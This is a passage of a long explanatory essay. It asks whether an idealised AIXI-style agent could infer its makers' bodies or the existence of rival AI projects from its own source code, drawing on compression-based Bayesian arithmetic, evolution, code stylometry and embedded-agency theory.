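These odds are better than even only if *L*<sub>0</sub> − *c*, the number of bits that the world model saves in describing the code, is greater than *K*(*W*), the length of the model itself. In terms of Bayes' rule, the world starts at odds of 2<sup>−*K*(*W*)</sup>, and the code supplies *L*<sub>0</sub> − *c* bits of evidence for it.

Here are two cases with invented numbers:

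| | Short file | Long file |
|---|---|---|
| *L*<sub>0</sub>, the bare description | 20,000 bits | 8,000,000 bits |
| *K*(*W*), the world program | 5,000 bits | 5,000 bits |
| *c*, the locator | 18,000 bits | 7,900,000 bits |
| Bits saved on the code | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Odds in favour of the world | 2<sup>−3,000</sup> | 2<sup>95,000</sup> |

The short file contains 2,000 bits of evidence for the world model. That would be overwhelming in ordinary life, but it is too little to offset the 5,000 bits needed to specify the world program. With the long file, the world model is far more probable, although it shortens the description by only 1.25%. To offset the length of the world program, the model has to save a quarter of the short file but only one part in 1,600 of the long one.

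A one-page program would provide even less evidence about the world than the short file. At 2,000 characters, it takes 16,000 bits as plain text. If ordinary compression reduces that to 6,000 bits, a 5,000-bit world would have to predict five-sixths of what is left. So an agent that read a page of Python like the recipe for AIXI would learn very little about who wrote it. The long file would be about a megabyte after compression, which is plausible for a large software project, and it could contain many traces of its authors. The 2010 participant who expected an AI to be a huge program was right that size matters.

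A large file shifts the odds only if it is idiosyncratic in ways that a model of its makers can partly predict. If the programmers pasted a million random bits into the file, *L*<sub>0</sub> and *c* would both rise by a million and the odds wouldn't change.

The result for the long file is also less secure than odds of 2<sup>95,000</sup> suggest. If physics takes 16,000 bits, as Hutter conjectures, the odds still favor the world, by 2<sup>84,000</sup>. If it takes the 160,000 bits of his ten-page program, the odds are against the world by 2<sup>60,000</sup>. A small error in the estimated length of a long description changes the odds enormously, and nobody knows any of these lengths to within 1%.

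One might object that the bare description is not a real rival. A file that a compressor can shrink still has authors, and Sunehag and Hutter observed that a program chosen only for its predictions isn't really a hypothesis. The agent could restrict itself to programs that contain a world with makers in it. *L*<sub>0</sub> would then no longer matter, and even the short file could shift the odds between one kind of maker and another. This restriction seems reasonable, but the agent would then believe in makers because it was instructed to consider nothing else, and its beliefs about what they are like would depend heavily on the prior when the file is short.

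The condition would also be much easier to meet if the agent had other experience. Hutter applies his measure to everything an observer has ever recorded, including school lessons and the results of experiments, and people have a lifetime of data to justify their belief in a physical world. If other data had already offset the 5,000 bits for the world program, the short file would favour the world by a factor of 2<sup>2,000</sup>. In the thought experiment, the agent has only one file, which must offset all 5,000 bits by itself.

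### Why the locator is so long

Specifying a location in the universe takes few bits. Hutter estimates that about 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> stars have ever existed, so singling out the Sun takes about 75 bits. Picking out the Earth from eight planets takes 3 more, and picking out one person from seven billion takes another 33, for a total of 111 bits. Specifying a point in space and time anywhere in the observable universe to the Planck scale, the finest scale that physicists usually treat as meaningful, would still take only about 820 bits.

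If the locator needed only an address, the argument would be very strong. With 1,000 bits for the address and for instructions on how to read the file, the 20,000-bit file would favour the 5,000-bit world by a factor of 2<sup>14,000</sup>.

But an address like "the third planet of this star" is useful only in a world that has already produced the star, the planet and the programmer. Whether a world produces them may depend on a vast number of accidents. Tegmark describes an experimenter called Angélica who measures the spins of *n* silver atoms, each equally likely to come out up or down. If nothing ever selects a single outcome, the final state contains every possible list of results and is still easy to describe. But each version of Angélica sees one particular list, and specifying which one takes *n* bits.

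If quantum events branch or have random outcomes, history is full of such accidents. A mutation can depend on one particle hitting one molecule, and the makers' bodies depend on a long series of mutations. Accidents also shaped their language and their companies. If the universe branches, the locator has to specify which branch the code is in. If it doesn't, the description of the world has to include the random outcomes instead. The total number of bits is the same in both cases. For theories that give only probabilities, Hutter adds −log<sub>2</sub> *P* bits to the length, where *P* is the probability the theory gives to the actual data. An outcome with a probability of 1/1,024 therefore adds ten bits.

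The locator would be much shorter if all the apparent randomness in physics were pseudorandom, the output of a small program, as Schmidhuber has argued. The accidents of evolution would then follow from the world program, and the locator would shrink to something like an address. Hutter agrees that a theory with such a generator would be much shorter than the existing ones, but nobody has found the generator.

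Even with true randomness, the locator doesn't have to record the whole of history. If a coin toss in the Bronze Age made no difference to the code, the same file appears in both branches. Specifying the result takes one more bit, which halves the weight of each branch, but their combined weight is unchanged. The locator only has to specify accidents that affected the code. These would include the ones that gave the makers their alphabet, but probably not the position of the Earth to the nearest metre.

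Most of the locator's bits in the long file would record the programmers' decisions, such as what to call a variable or which function to write first. A simulation of physics and evolution can make some of these choices more likely than others, but it can't predict them in detail. The bare description can't either, so most of these bits cancel when the two are compared. Hutter makes the same simplification when he compares theories, leaving out bits that none of them predicts because they add the same amount to each.

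A locator can always ignore the world and contain the bare description of the code, so *c* never needs to be much more than *L*<sub>0</sub>. The world and locator together are then about *K*(*W*) bits longer than the bare description, because the program still has to specify a world that it doesn't use to produce the code. Programs like this pass the agent's test because they print the code, but this is no evidence for their worlds.

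### Cruder models of the makers

The agent can use its makers' habits to predict the code without simulating a universe. Suppose that the file contains 500 numerical constants, and that most are round numbers in base ten. A rule describing this pattern might take 50 bits to state and save an average of four bits on each constant, for a net saving of 1,950 bits. The rule doesn't have to mention fingers, planets or atoms. With more rules, about the words that programmers use for names and the mistakes they tend to make, the agent would have a rough model that amounts to "some engineers wrote this".

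Hutter's method for scoring incomplete theories covers such models. It adds up the length of the theory, the length of the part that connects it to the observations, and the length of a table of every bit that the theory gets wrong or leaves open. Suppose that a rough model of the engineers takes 2,000 bits and leaves 7,902,000 bits of the long file to specify. Its total is 7,904,000 bits, compared with 7,905,000 for the full world and its locator. The rough model achieves 98% of the full world's saving on the code and is itself shorter, so it wins by a factor of 2<sup>1,000</sup>. If it left 7,904,000 bits to specify instead, the full world would win by the same factor, so a change of 2,000 bits in a description of about eight million is enough to reverse the agent's view.

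This is a serious problem for the argument, because the agent learns a fact about its makers only if the fact is part of the model that outweighs the others, or follows from it. The rough model might include the fact that the engineers count in tens but nothing about their bodies. An agent that used it could be practically certain that somebody had written the code, and know what language they wrote in, without learning anything about their anatomy. The original argument needs the full world to outweigh every cruder model as well as the bare description.

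The full world has the advantage of connecting facts that a list of rules leaves separate. In a world with evolution, the makers' fingers explain why they count in tens, and the ancestry that gave them those fingers also explains the rest of their bodies. But an explanation reduces the agent's total number of bits only if it saves more bits than it adds. Stating directly that the makers use base ten takes very few bits, so explaining it through their hands saves little unless other features of the code also depend on hands.

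Hutter describes a similar trade-off when he compares theories of the planets using the astronomical tables available in 1600. A Sun-centred theory has to include a conversion from its own coordinates to what people see from the Earth, and an Earth-centred theory doesn't. If both fitted the tables perfectly, the Sun-centred theory would be better only if its simpler orbits shortened it by more than the conversion lengthened it. But it is also more accurate, and the Earth-centred theory needs extra information to correct its additional errors. Hutter thinks this clearly settles the comparison in favour of the Sun-centred theory.

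Something like this could happen with a sufficiently large program. If the agent needed 1,000 rules of 50 bits each to capture its makers' habits, the list would take 50,000 bits. A 5,000-bit world that made a third of those rules unnecessary would save nearly 17,000, provided that the locator didn't need most of the savings to specify the accidents behind those rules. It's hard to say how often that condition would be met. The rules most likely to follow from physics with few extra bits are ones that would be true of almost any engineers, such as a preference for code that runs quickly. Rules peculiar to the actual makers probably depend on accidents, which may take about as many bits to specify as the rules themselves.

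### If physics is not computable

The argument so far assumes that a program generates the makers' world. Hutter lists this among his assumptions, and it is built into the Solomonoff prior, whose hypotheses are all programs. If no program generates the actual world, that world has a prior probability of zero, and Bayes' rule can't raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

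The real numbers in the equations of physics don't by themselves create this problem. A constant of nature could have infinitely many digits with no pattern, but finite data depend on only some of them. Hutter notes that for well-behaved theories, a constant needs about ½ log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits of precision for *n* observations, plus a fixed amount. For a million observations that is about 10 bits, or 200 for twenty constants. In a chaotic classical system, a tiny error in the starting state grows exponentially, so the program needs more digits the longer it has to simulate. But Tegmark argues that the quantum state of the whole universe evolves without chaos, so a program can calculate it to any chosen accuracy in a finite number of steps.

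A more serious case would be a physical process that does something no program can. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* gives the example of an alien who claims to have a device that decides the truth of any statement in some powerful logic. Even a version of Solomonoff's method that used that logic for its hypotheses would assign the claim probability zero, because the logic can't define its own truths, by Tarski's undefinability theorem. A person would allow at least a small chance that the alien was right. The ordinary Solomonoff prior likewise assigns probability zero to the claim that a device is a halting oracle.

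Considering only computable worlds may do little harm when the question is about the makers of a finite file. Suppose the programmers had a halting oracle, asked it which of 100 programs in their file eventually stop, and pasted in the answers. No computable world contains the oracle, but one can contain a table of its answers, which takes at most 100 bits to specify. About seven bits are enough, because a hypothesis that specifies how many of the 100 programs stop can run them all side by side until that many have stopped, and the rest never will.

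If a computable method of assigning probabilities to data takes 10,000 bits to write down, the Solomonoff prior gives any data at least about 2<sup>−10,000</sup> times the probability that the method gives them, however long the data are and whatever kind of world they came from. So if some computable approximation of the makers' world predicts the file well, the agent will predict it nearly as well, apart from a fixed penalty. The premise that the world has a short program can therefore be weakened to the premise that a short program approximates the makers' world closely enough to predict the traces they left in the code.

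The guarantee covers predictions, but the agent's picture of the world could still be wrong. An approximate world might contain the same animals with the same bodies but have different fundamental laws. That difference wouldn't affect an inference about the animals' legs, but it would undermine one about whether physics is computable.

One response is to enlarge the set of hypotheses, for instance by letting them consult a halting oracle. *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction* argues that no enlargement would be enough. For any way of assigning probabilities to whole numbers, there is a smallest number whose probability is below some extremely small threshold. This description is short, so the number seems to deserve a higher probability than it gets. In the discussion, a reader objected that the phrase doesn't count as a description, because nobody could use it to compute the number.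 The reply was that we can't be sure physics rules out a device that could find the number and show it to us.

Another participant suggested assuming that there is no relevant uncomputable physics. A prior of zero expresses complete certainty about this, which is hard to defend as a claim about the universe. It is much easier to accept as a working assumption about a source file, because everything the makers typed is a finite string, which some program can print whatever their physics was like.

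## Two test cases: human legs and other AI projects

The thought experiment centres on two facts, that the makers walk on two legs and that other AI projects exist. We can test whether the code could reveal either fact by imagining a world as similar to ours as possible except that the fact is false, and considering which lines of the source file would change. If none would, the file is no evidence about the fact.

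Programmers with the bodies of centaurs would have four legs, but they would also have two arms and ten fingers, and could use the same keyboards and mathematics as we do. Their code for multiplying matrices or saving a file would probably be identical to ours. A comment might mention their bodies, but it is hard to think of a function that would have to change. So the code can provide only indirect evidence about how many legs its makers have, through some other fact about them that is more common in two-legged species.

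### From round numbers to legs

The obvious clue to how many legs the makers have is the way they count. Constants such as 100 and 1,000 suggest that they count in tens, which suggests that they have hands with ten fingers in total. If they use their hands for typing and making things, they may not walk on them, so if they have four limbs, they may walk on two legs.

Each of these steps can fail. The Maya counted in twenties and the Babylonians in sixties, though they had ten fingers like everyone else. Chimpanzees and gorillas also have ten fingers, but usually walk on their knuckles. The round numbers also don't indicate that the makers have four limbs. Centaurs in myth have free hands and four legs, and an elephant picks things up with its trunk, which isn't a limb.

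Even when every step is reasonable, a chain like this gets weaker as it gets longer. Here is a version with invented probabilities:

| Link | Probability if the makers fit the description | Probability if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Makers who walk on two legs have ten fingers | 50% | 40% |
| Makers with ten fingers count in tens | 80% | 10% |
| Makers who count in tens write many round decimal constants | 80% | 4% |

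The last row has a likelihood ratio of 20, the same as in the earlier example of makers who count in tens. But the agent is trying to infer whether its makers have two legs. The probability of counting in tens is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 45%, for two-legged makers and 38% for others. Repeating the calculation for the last row gives a 38.2% chance of round constants from two-legged makers and a 32.9% chance from others. The ratio is only 1.16, which would raise a 20% probability of two-legged makers to 22.5%.

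Better evidence about counting would hardly help. Even if the agent knew for certain that its makers had ten fingers, the ratio would be only 50 to 40, or 1.25, and round numbers can't be stronger evidence for two legs than the fingers themselves. The result therefore depends mostly on the biological question in the first row.

### Do tool users need to walk upright?

The agent has no biology textbook, so it would have to get the numbers in the first row by simulating evolution in its candidate worlds and counting the results. People can't do that, but they can look at Earth, the one planet where they know how evolution turned out.

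Most vertebrates walk on four legs, but bipedalism has evolved independently several times, as *The Spine* notes. Birds inherited it from dinosaurs, kangaroos hop on two legs, and gibbons walk on two when they come down from the trees. Grinham, VanBuren and Norman (2019), in *Testing for a facultative locomotor mode in the acquisition of archosaur bipedality*, counted its origins among early archosaurs, the group of reptiles that includes crocodiles and dinosaurs. They collected published judgements about how 108 of these animals and their relatives walked, placed the animals on two family trees, and estimated how their ancestors had walked. They found seven separate origins of full-time bipedalism and 14 of part-time bipedalism. When they left out 15 animals whose posture they knew only from published drawings, they found five full-time origins instead of seven.

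So other animals besides humans have evolved to walk on two legs. That is a reason to give two-legged makers a higher probability, but the agent would have this reason before it opened the file. It is also weaker than it looks, because all seven origins were among related four-limbed animals and don't indicate how common bipedalism would be on a planet where animals have six limbs. Bipeds can also use their free forelimbs in many ways. Grinham and colleagues mention handling tools, flying, digging, fighting and communicating, and in birds the forelimbs became wings.

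The agent also needs to know whether a species that makes complicated things is especially likely to be two-legged. An animal doesn't need to be two-legged to use tools. *Complex Tasks Force Hand Laterality and Technological Behaviour in Naturalistically Housed Chimpanzees* describes chimpanzees cracking nuts with stones, and notes that some other mammals, birds and insects also handle objects. Building computers requires much more, including mines, factories and the ability to do delicate work for hours at a time. Perhaps only a species with permanently free hands would manage it.

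In the human lineage, upright walking seems to have come well before stone tools. According to Key's (2026) review, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, fossil footprints in Tanzania show that hominins, the group that contains humans and their extinct relatives, were walking on two legs 3.66 million years ago. The oldest known flaked stone tools, from a site in Kenya, are about 3.3 million years old. The first such tools were probably older than any found so far, and the review includes a statistical estimate of about 3.9 million years. But the earliest evidence for bipedalism is older still, at around 6 million years, according to *Peak pressure experienced by the human hand during suspension and vertical climbing*.

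Partly because of this order, Key explains, researchers have rarely attributed upright walking to tools. They usually attribute it to clambering upright through trees and to life in woodland that was breaking up into patches. The review does suggest ways tools could have contributed. For example, an animal that uses its hands to walk can't easily carry a sharp stone in them, and a bonobo named Kanzi carried stone flakes in his mouth. If naturally sharp stones were useful to early hominins, those who could carry them while walking upright would have had an advantage. Key presents this as conjecture and allows that perhaps none of the proposed mechanisms operated.

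The best support for a link between hands and legs is a thumb bone from *Orrorin*, a very early biped. The bone's shape shows that *Orrorin* could hold objects precisely long before the first stone tools. *Early Origin for Human-Like Precision Grasping* concludes that this fits the hypothesis that skilful hands and upright walking evolved together, each favouring the other.

Still, the history of one lineage can't show how often four-legged species get as far as writing software, which the agent needs to know. The more rarely they do, the stronger the evidence that free hands provide for two legs, whichever evolved first. Only one species is known to have got that far, and one example isn't enough to tell whether having two legs is a requirement or a coincidence. An ideal agent could count programmers across all its simulated worlds, but the answer would then come from its prior and not from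 the file.

### Two cues from the same ten fingers

Suppose, generously, that two-legged makers are three times as likely as others to produce the round numbers, and that the prior odds for two legs are 1 to 4. Both figures are invented. The posterior odds are then 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. This is more than twice the agent's initial 20%, but two legs are still less likely than not.

Now the agent notices that the program keeps ten backup copies of its work and deletes the oldest whenever it makes an eleventh. On its own, this would also be three times as likely if the program's makers had two legs. If the agent multiplies by 3 again, the odds become 9 to 4 and the probability rises to 69%.

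That second multiplication is correct only if, once the agent has fixed whether its makers are two-legged, seeing one cue doesn't change the probability of the other. Here it does, because if the agent has already concluded from the constants that its makers have ten fingers, it should expect things to come in tens whether those makers have two legs or four. The backup copies therefore add no evidence about legs, and the probability stays at 43%.

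The general rule is to multiply the ratio for the first cue by the ratio for the second cue given the first:

| Relation between the cues | Ratio for the second cue, given the first | Posterior odds | Probability of two legs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| Partly overlapping | 1.5 | 4.5 to 4 | 53% |
| Both due to the same ten fingers | 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |

The error grows quickly with the number of cues. Ten independent cues, each with a ratio of 3, would multiply the odds by 59,049 and make two legs 99.99% certain, but ten cues that all follow from having ten fingers would leave the probability at 43%. A source file can contain hundreds of round numbers, so a person who counts them as separate cues can make one weak cue look like overwhelming evidence. The idealised agent wouldn't make this mistake, because the probability it gives to the whole file takes account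 of every connection between the cues.

The vocabulary of programming might provide a more useful cue, one that doesn't depend on fingers. Programmers call the text at the top of a page a header and the text at the bottom a footer, which fits a body with its head above its feet better than one with its head at the front. But the file contains only the letters of the word "footer" next to some instructions for printing at the bottom of a page, and nothing in the file connects the word to a body. To understand it, the agent would first have to find a world in which people speak English, and by then it would have much better evidence about their legs. A system that had learned English from human writing would understand the word immediately, but it would already have read about legs.

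### Signs of other AI projects

If the project that produced the file were the only one of its kind, many more lines would look odd. Programmers work with other people's code and compare their results with other people's, which leaves traces in the code they write.

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems for comparing systems, are probably the clearest sign of other AI projects. In *Style, Not Self*, for example, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) had twelve language models solve problems from the programming benchmark MBPP, and five of them also solve problems from HumanEval and DS-1000. Code that loads one of these collections, converts it from an inconvenient format, and prints the score next to a list of earlier scores would be strange in a world with no other systems to compare. A team working alone would still need to test its program, but it could write its own problems in whatever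 format it liked.

Borrowed libraries (packages of reusable code) show that other programmers exist, but not necessarily that anyone else is building AI, since almost anyone could use a library for reading files or drawing graphs. A library copied into the project in full can reveal more, because it may contain functions that the project never calls. If these functions train kinds of neural network that the project doesn't use, somebody else probably wanted them.

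Licences give strangers permission to copy code, so they are good evidence that people share software. But programmers use the same few licences for all kinds of programs, so once the agent knows about the libraries, a licence adds little evidence about other AI projects.

Signs of haste in the source code are weaker evidence of a race against a rival than they might seem. The file might contain a disabled test, the same function pasted in three places, and a note to fix a problem after the launch. A race would produce all of these, but so would a shortage of money or a programmer who wanted to finish for the day.

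With invented ratios and the same prior odds of 1 to 4 as before, the calculation could go like this:

| Trace | Explanation without other AI projects | Ratio, given the traces above | Probability of other projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison on a named benchmark | The team invented the benchmark and is comparing its own old versions | 30 | 88% |
| Unused library functions for other kinds of network | The library's programmers were planning ahead | 2 | 94% |
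| A standard licence | Programmers attach it to everything | 1 | 94% |
| Signs of haste | The money was running out | 1.2 | 95% |

The ratio for the library functions might be 5 if they were the only trace. It is lower here because a public benchmark already suggests a community of researchers, which would also produce shared libraries. This is the same dependence that made the ten backup copies useless as evidence, but here it only weakens the case, because the traces don't all have a single cause and the first one is strong enough to matter by itself.

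A more general argument, which doesn't use these details, is that a civilisation that can write one such program probably writes several. It needs computers, research, programming languages, trained programmers and a reason to want AI, and these are rarely available to only one team. The argument is plausible but not certain, since a secret government programme might be years ahead of everyone else, or the first team might start before anyone else has thought of the idea. It also depends on what "exist" means, because other projects are much more likely to exist at some time than to have existed when the programmers typed the file.

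This argument would apply to any AI's source code, because the only fact it uses from the file is that somebody wrote an AI. The rest comes from the agent's prior over worlds, in which most civilisations with one AI project may have others. If that consideration changed the starting odds from 1:4 to 4:1, the agent would start with a probability of 80%, and the traces in the table would raise it to 99.7%.

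A world with ten AI projects has ten chances to produce this exact file, but whether it gets extra weight for this depends on the locator. If the locator gives coordinates in space and time, its length doesn't depend on the number of projects, so ten equally promising projects give the world ten times the weight of one. If the locator instead refers to "the seventh AI project", it needs about 3.3 bits to choose among ten, which exactly cancels the gain.

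### Why other projects are easier to infer than legs

Other AI projects affect source code directly, because programmers copy from them, compete with them and measure their own work against them, whereas legs affect it through a long chain of causes that includes the evolution of hands and the history of counting. The claim about other AI projects is also easier to satisfy, since a single one anywhere in the makers' world makes it true, while the claim about legs requires the makers to walk in a particular way.

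The model that compresses the file best is also more likely to include other AI projects than human legs. A rough model of "engineers in a busy research field" could help predict benchmark names, library calls and file formats, so it might save more bits than it takes to describe. Adding "with two legs" would lengthen the description by a few bits and save almost none.

Even so, the agent can't strictly deduce either fact. Even if we ignore files typed by coin tosses, the evidence could mislead in fairly ordinary ways. Every rival project might have closed a month before the programmers finished the file, with its benchmarks still in use. Somebody might have invented a table of competitors to impress an investor. A message carrying a rival company's digital signature would be very strong evidence that the rival existed, but it would prove only that somebody had the signing key. Four-legged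 centaurs with ten fingers could have written exactly the same program. The agent can assign these possibilities very low probabilities if the file justifies it, but no amount of calculation can rule them out, because they are logically consistent with the file.

### What programmers' style reveals

None of the likelihood ratios above come from measurements. Researchers in the related field of code stylometry have measured how well code reveals who wrote it, and they have found that even short programs carry a surprising amount of information about their authors.

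Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues ran the best-known early experiment, described in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015). They used C++ programs from Google Code Jam, a competition in which everybody solves the same problems, so that differences between programs would reflect style more than purpose. They collected nine programs by each contestant, averaging about 70 lines, and measured features such as word choice, indentation and the shape of the syntax tree, a diagram of how a program's instructions are nested. They then trained a classifier on eight of each contestant's programs and tested whether it could identify who wrote the ninth.

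The classifier was right about 95% of the time with 250 programmers who had all solved the same nine problems. Accuracy rose to 98% with 250 people and a mixture of problems from different years, perhaps because the choice of problems gave additional clues. With 1,600 programmers, it was about 93%. Picking out one of 1,600 equally likely people takes 10.6 bits, and a classifier this accurate must be getting at least 9.5 of them from the code. Only 1% of the 928 most useful features concerned layout, while 44% concerned syntax, which is harder to disguise. *When Coding Style Survives Compilation* (Caliskan, 2015) later identified programmers from executable programs, after a compiler had translated their source code into machine instructions.

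Competition entries are an unusually clean test. Horváth, Pietriková and Spinellis (2026), in *Bridging Behavioral Biometrics and Source Code Stylometry*, surveyed 47 studies from 2012 to 2025 and found that 25 used entries from Google Code Jam. Almost none dealt with code written by several people, as most large programs are, presumably including the huge AI of the thought experiment. *Stylometric Defenses Against Author Impersonation in Software Repositories* (2026) reports that accuracy falls sharply in real software projects, and that edits that don't change a program's behaviour can mislead the classifiers.

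More recent methods need less material from each person. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* (2025) used large language models to identify who wrote code on GitHub, where programmers share their projects. With only one reference program for each author, the models were right up to 65% of the time for 500 C++ programmers and 68.7% for 686 Java programmers. This is less accurate than the 2015 experiment, but the conditions were much harder.

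Language models leave their own marks in the code they write. *Detection of LLM-Generated Java Code Using Discretized Nested Bigrams* (2025) distinguished Java code by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from human code with over 96% accuracy on 976 files. *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer* (2025) trained a classifier to tell which of five language models had written a C program, a task on which guessing would be right 20% of the time. Later papers report the classifier's accuracy as 94.5% (*The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, 2025) and 95.4% (*Can Multi-Agent LLMs Identify Their Peers?*, 2026).

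These classifiers learn from labelled examples, and an agent with only its own code has none. The 2015 classifier could match a habit of deep nesting to a particular contestant because it had eight other programs labelled with that contestant's name. Without the names, it could have detected the nesting but not linked it to anyone. A classifier that can reject every known candidate still needs labelled examples of those candidates. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues trained a classifier on 30 programmers and tested it on 420 files by 30 others. It rejected any match with a confidence below 15%, which led it to correctly reject all 420 files, but this showed only that none of the 30 known programmers had written them.

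Training a classifier to detect legs would be harder still, because the training data would need programs by both two-legged species and others, and all human programmers belong to one species. Language models are the nearest exception, since they write code and have no legs, but the features that distinguish their code have nothing to do with bodies. *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13* mentions the number of lines and blank lines, the proportion of comments, and the number of paths through the program. Machine-written code also contains many round decimal numbers, because the models learned from people who count in tens. An agent that inferred from those numbers that the author had ten fingers would be wrong, because the fingers belong to the people whose code the model learned from.

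Some methods are called "zero-shot" because they need no training for the particular task, but they still use more than one file. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) describes a way to test whether a suspected language model produced a collection of code. The test needs about 2,000 samples and the probabilities that the suspected model assigns to them. An agent trying to identify unknown makers has no suspected model from which to get these probabilities.

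A test from September 2026 comes closer to the agent's situation. Barkhordar and Thapa showed language models a single solution to a programming problem and asked whether they had written it. Balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on their own code and on other models' code, was between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. When the models had to pick their own solution from a pair, their success depended largely on whether it was the longer one. After the researchers removed comments and standardised the variable names, most of the results they retested were at chance. A classifier trained on labelled examples could still tell most of the cleaned-up pairs apart. So the code contained information about which model had written it, but the models couldn't use it to recognise their own work.

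Unlimited computation would let the idealised agent find every such pattern, but it can't calculate the missing labels, because they are data. It could still compare different parts of its own file. If half the functions have long names and many comments, and the other half have short names and no comments, more than one person probably wrote them. *I Can Find You in Seconds!* tested language models on a similar task, deciding whether the same person had written two programs, without giving them labelled examples. They scored up to 0.78 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Those models had already learned from large amounts of other people's code how much one programmer's style normally varies. An agent with a single file would have to get that from its prior.

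## Whether the idealised agent has source code and could find itself in the world

An agent that uses the Solomonoff prior exactly can't be an ordinary program, because no program can calculate that prior. So the agent in the thought experiment has no source code to read. It has a definition, which can be very short, but a definition doesn't always provide a way to compute what it defines. For example, "the number of 100-state Turing machines that eventually stop" defines one number without giving any way to find it.

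This problem arises when the same agent is supposed both to be an ideal reasoner and to read its own code. It didn't arise in the 2010 discussion, because that was about an AI somebody had built. There are at least three ways to fix the scenario, but they support different conclusions.

### What the code could be

The file could contain a computable approximation of the ideal agent. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that AIXI itself is not limit computable, so no program can produce guesses that always converge to its choices. The paper also shows that a version whose expected reward is within a small margin of the best is limit computable. Without this margin, a program that keeps improving its estimates might switch forever between two buttons worth exactly the same. If it may choose any button within 0.01 of the best, it can eventually settle on one.

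An approximation has an ordinary source file, with whatever traces its programmers left in it, but its computation is bounded, so it can't run every candidate world. *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares, 2015) gives an example. Suppose an approximation considers only programs shorter than 30 bits and runs each for up to 1,000 steps per turn. There are about a billion such programs, so the approximation may need about a trillion steps per turn, and a world that contains it must perform at least as many. The 1,000-step limit rules that world out, so, as Soares points out, the approximation would give zero probability to its own existence.

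This does not rule out inferences about the makers. Programmers finish a file before anyone runs it, so a hypothesis could simulate their world up to that moment and stop. But the agent's computer is a tiny part of the makers' world, and simulating that world's history in detail would probably take far more steps than the computer could perform. The approximation would have to use cruder models, such as "some engineers wrote this", which contain little information about anyone's body.

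The code could instead call an oracle. A page of Python for AIXI could include a line that calls a halting oracle to check whether a program stops. The file would then be complete. But the agent's hypotheses are all ordinary programs, so none of them contains a working halting oracle. Some do contain people who write calls to oracles they don't have, as theorists do in papers. An agent that read the file would therefore conclude that somebody wrote its code as an illustration and never ran it with a real oracle. It could be wrong about this even if it correctly inferred other facts about its authors, such as that they have legs.

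Adding machines with halting oracles to the hypotheses doesn't solve this. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains that the same difficulty returns with any deterministic oracle. Machines that use the oracle can't compute the best predictor for their own class. A stronger oracle makes that predictor computable, but it also creates a larger class of machines, which again can't compute the best predictor for their class.

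The simplest fix is to show the ideal agent another system's code. This removes the contradiction and leaves the calculations about round numbers and benchmarks unchanged, but the agent would then be learning about the other system's makers rather than its own. Its success would show only that the code contains the information, which the other system would still have to find with its own limited abilities.

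### The video game and the anvil

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons, but nothing in the game can directly alter the player's mind. The paper calls AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes, who held that the mind is separate from the physical world.

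No evidence could persuade AIXI to give up this view, because in every one of its hypotheses, a program receives AIXI's actions from outside and returns percepts. AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't be part of any of these programs. At most, a program could contain a computable imitation of AIXI.

Even ordinary programs with unlimited time may be unable to predict each other perfectly. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) use the game of Matching Pennies, in which two players each choose heads or tails. The first player wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose each has the other's source code and can predict the other's choice. If the first is going to choose heads, the second will choose tails, but then the first should choose tails as well, and so on. If each player tries to predict the other by running the other's code, neither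 program finishes.

The best-known example of how dualism could harm an agent involves an anvil hanging above its computer. Critics such as Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger have argued that AIXI can't understand how the world could destroy it, so it might drop the anvil to see what would happen. None of its hypotheses identifies the computer under the anvil as the thing making its decisions.

Bensinger thinks AIXI is very unlikely to learn to expect an endless run of zeros after certain events, which a defender could offer as a fair substitute for expecting death. In AIXI's experience, every run of zeros has eventually been followed by a 1, and every punishment has ended. The simplest program that fits such a long and complicated history probably won't predict zeros forever from the moment the anvil lands.

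The criticism also applies to computable versions. *The Problem with AIXI* points out that AIXI-*tl* would be a physical object, so its surroundings could affect it other than through its percepts. Soares illustrates this with a box of ten prizes. An agent can take one prize, or crack the box open and take them all. Cracking it takes a very long calculation, and a thermometer destroys the prizes if the agent gives off too much heat. The reward therefore depends on how hard the agent's computer works as well as on the action it chooses.

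In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) finds this example unconvincing because an approximation that controls its own calculations can learn from experience which of them produce heat. Hutter has also rejected the anvil story in conversations with Wyeth, arguing that people historically believed in an immaterial soul and mostly got along fine. One objection is that people also feel pain, and those who can't feel it often injure themselves badly. Wyeth agrees that engineers might need to give AIXI something similar through its rewards.

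Wyeth and Hutter also designed a variant that Wyeth calls hardened AIXI. At every step, it works out which actions it would have chosen in the past and compares them with what its body did. If engineers harmlessly interfere with its computer and its robot arm moves the wrong way, it can attribute the mistake to the environment. From enough such incidents, it could infer that dropping an anvil on the computer would permanently ruin its control of the arm. It would then avoid doing so, although it still couldn't represent that the computer produces its decisions.

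Dualism matters less for the question of whether the programmers have legs. A hypothesis can include programmers who type a file even if it doesn't include AIXI itself. AIXI can then learn about their bodies, much as a player learns about the characters in a game, but it can't conclude that these programmers made it.

### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano use a reflective oracle to avoid the paradox in Matching Pennies. The oracle answers questions about machines that can call the same oracle. Each question has the form "Is the probability that machine *M* outputs 1 greater than *p*?" The oracle answers yes if the probability is greater than *p* and no if it is smaller. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

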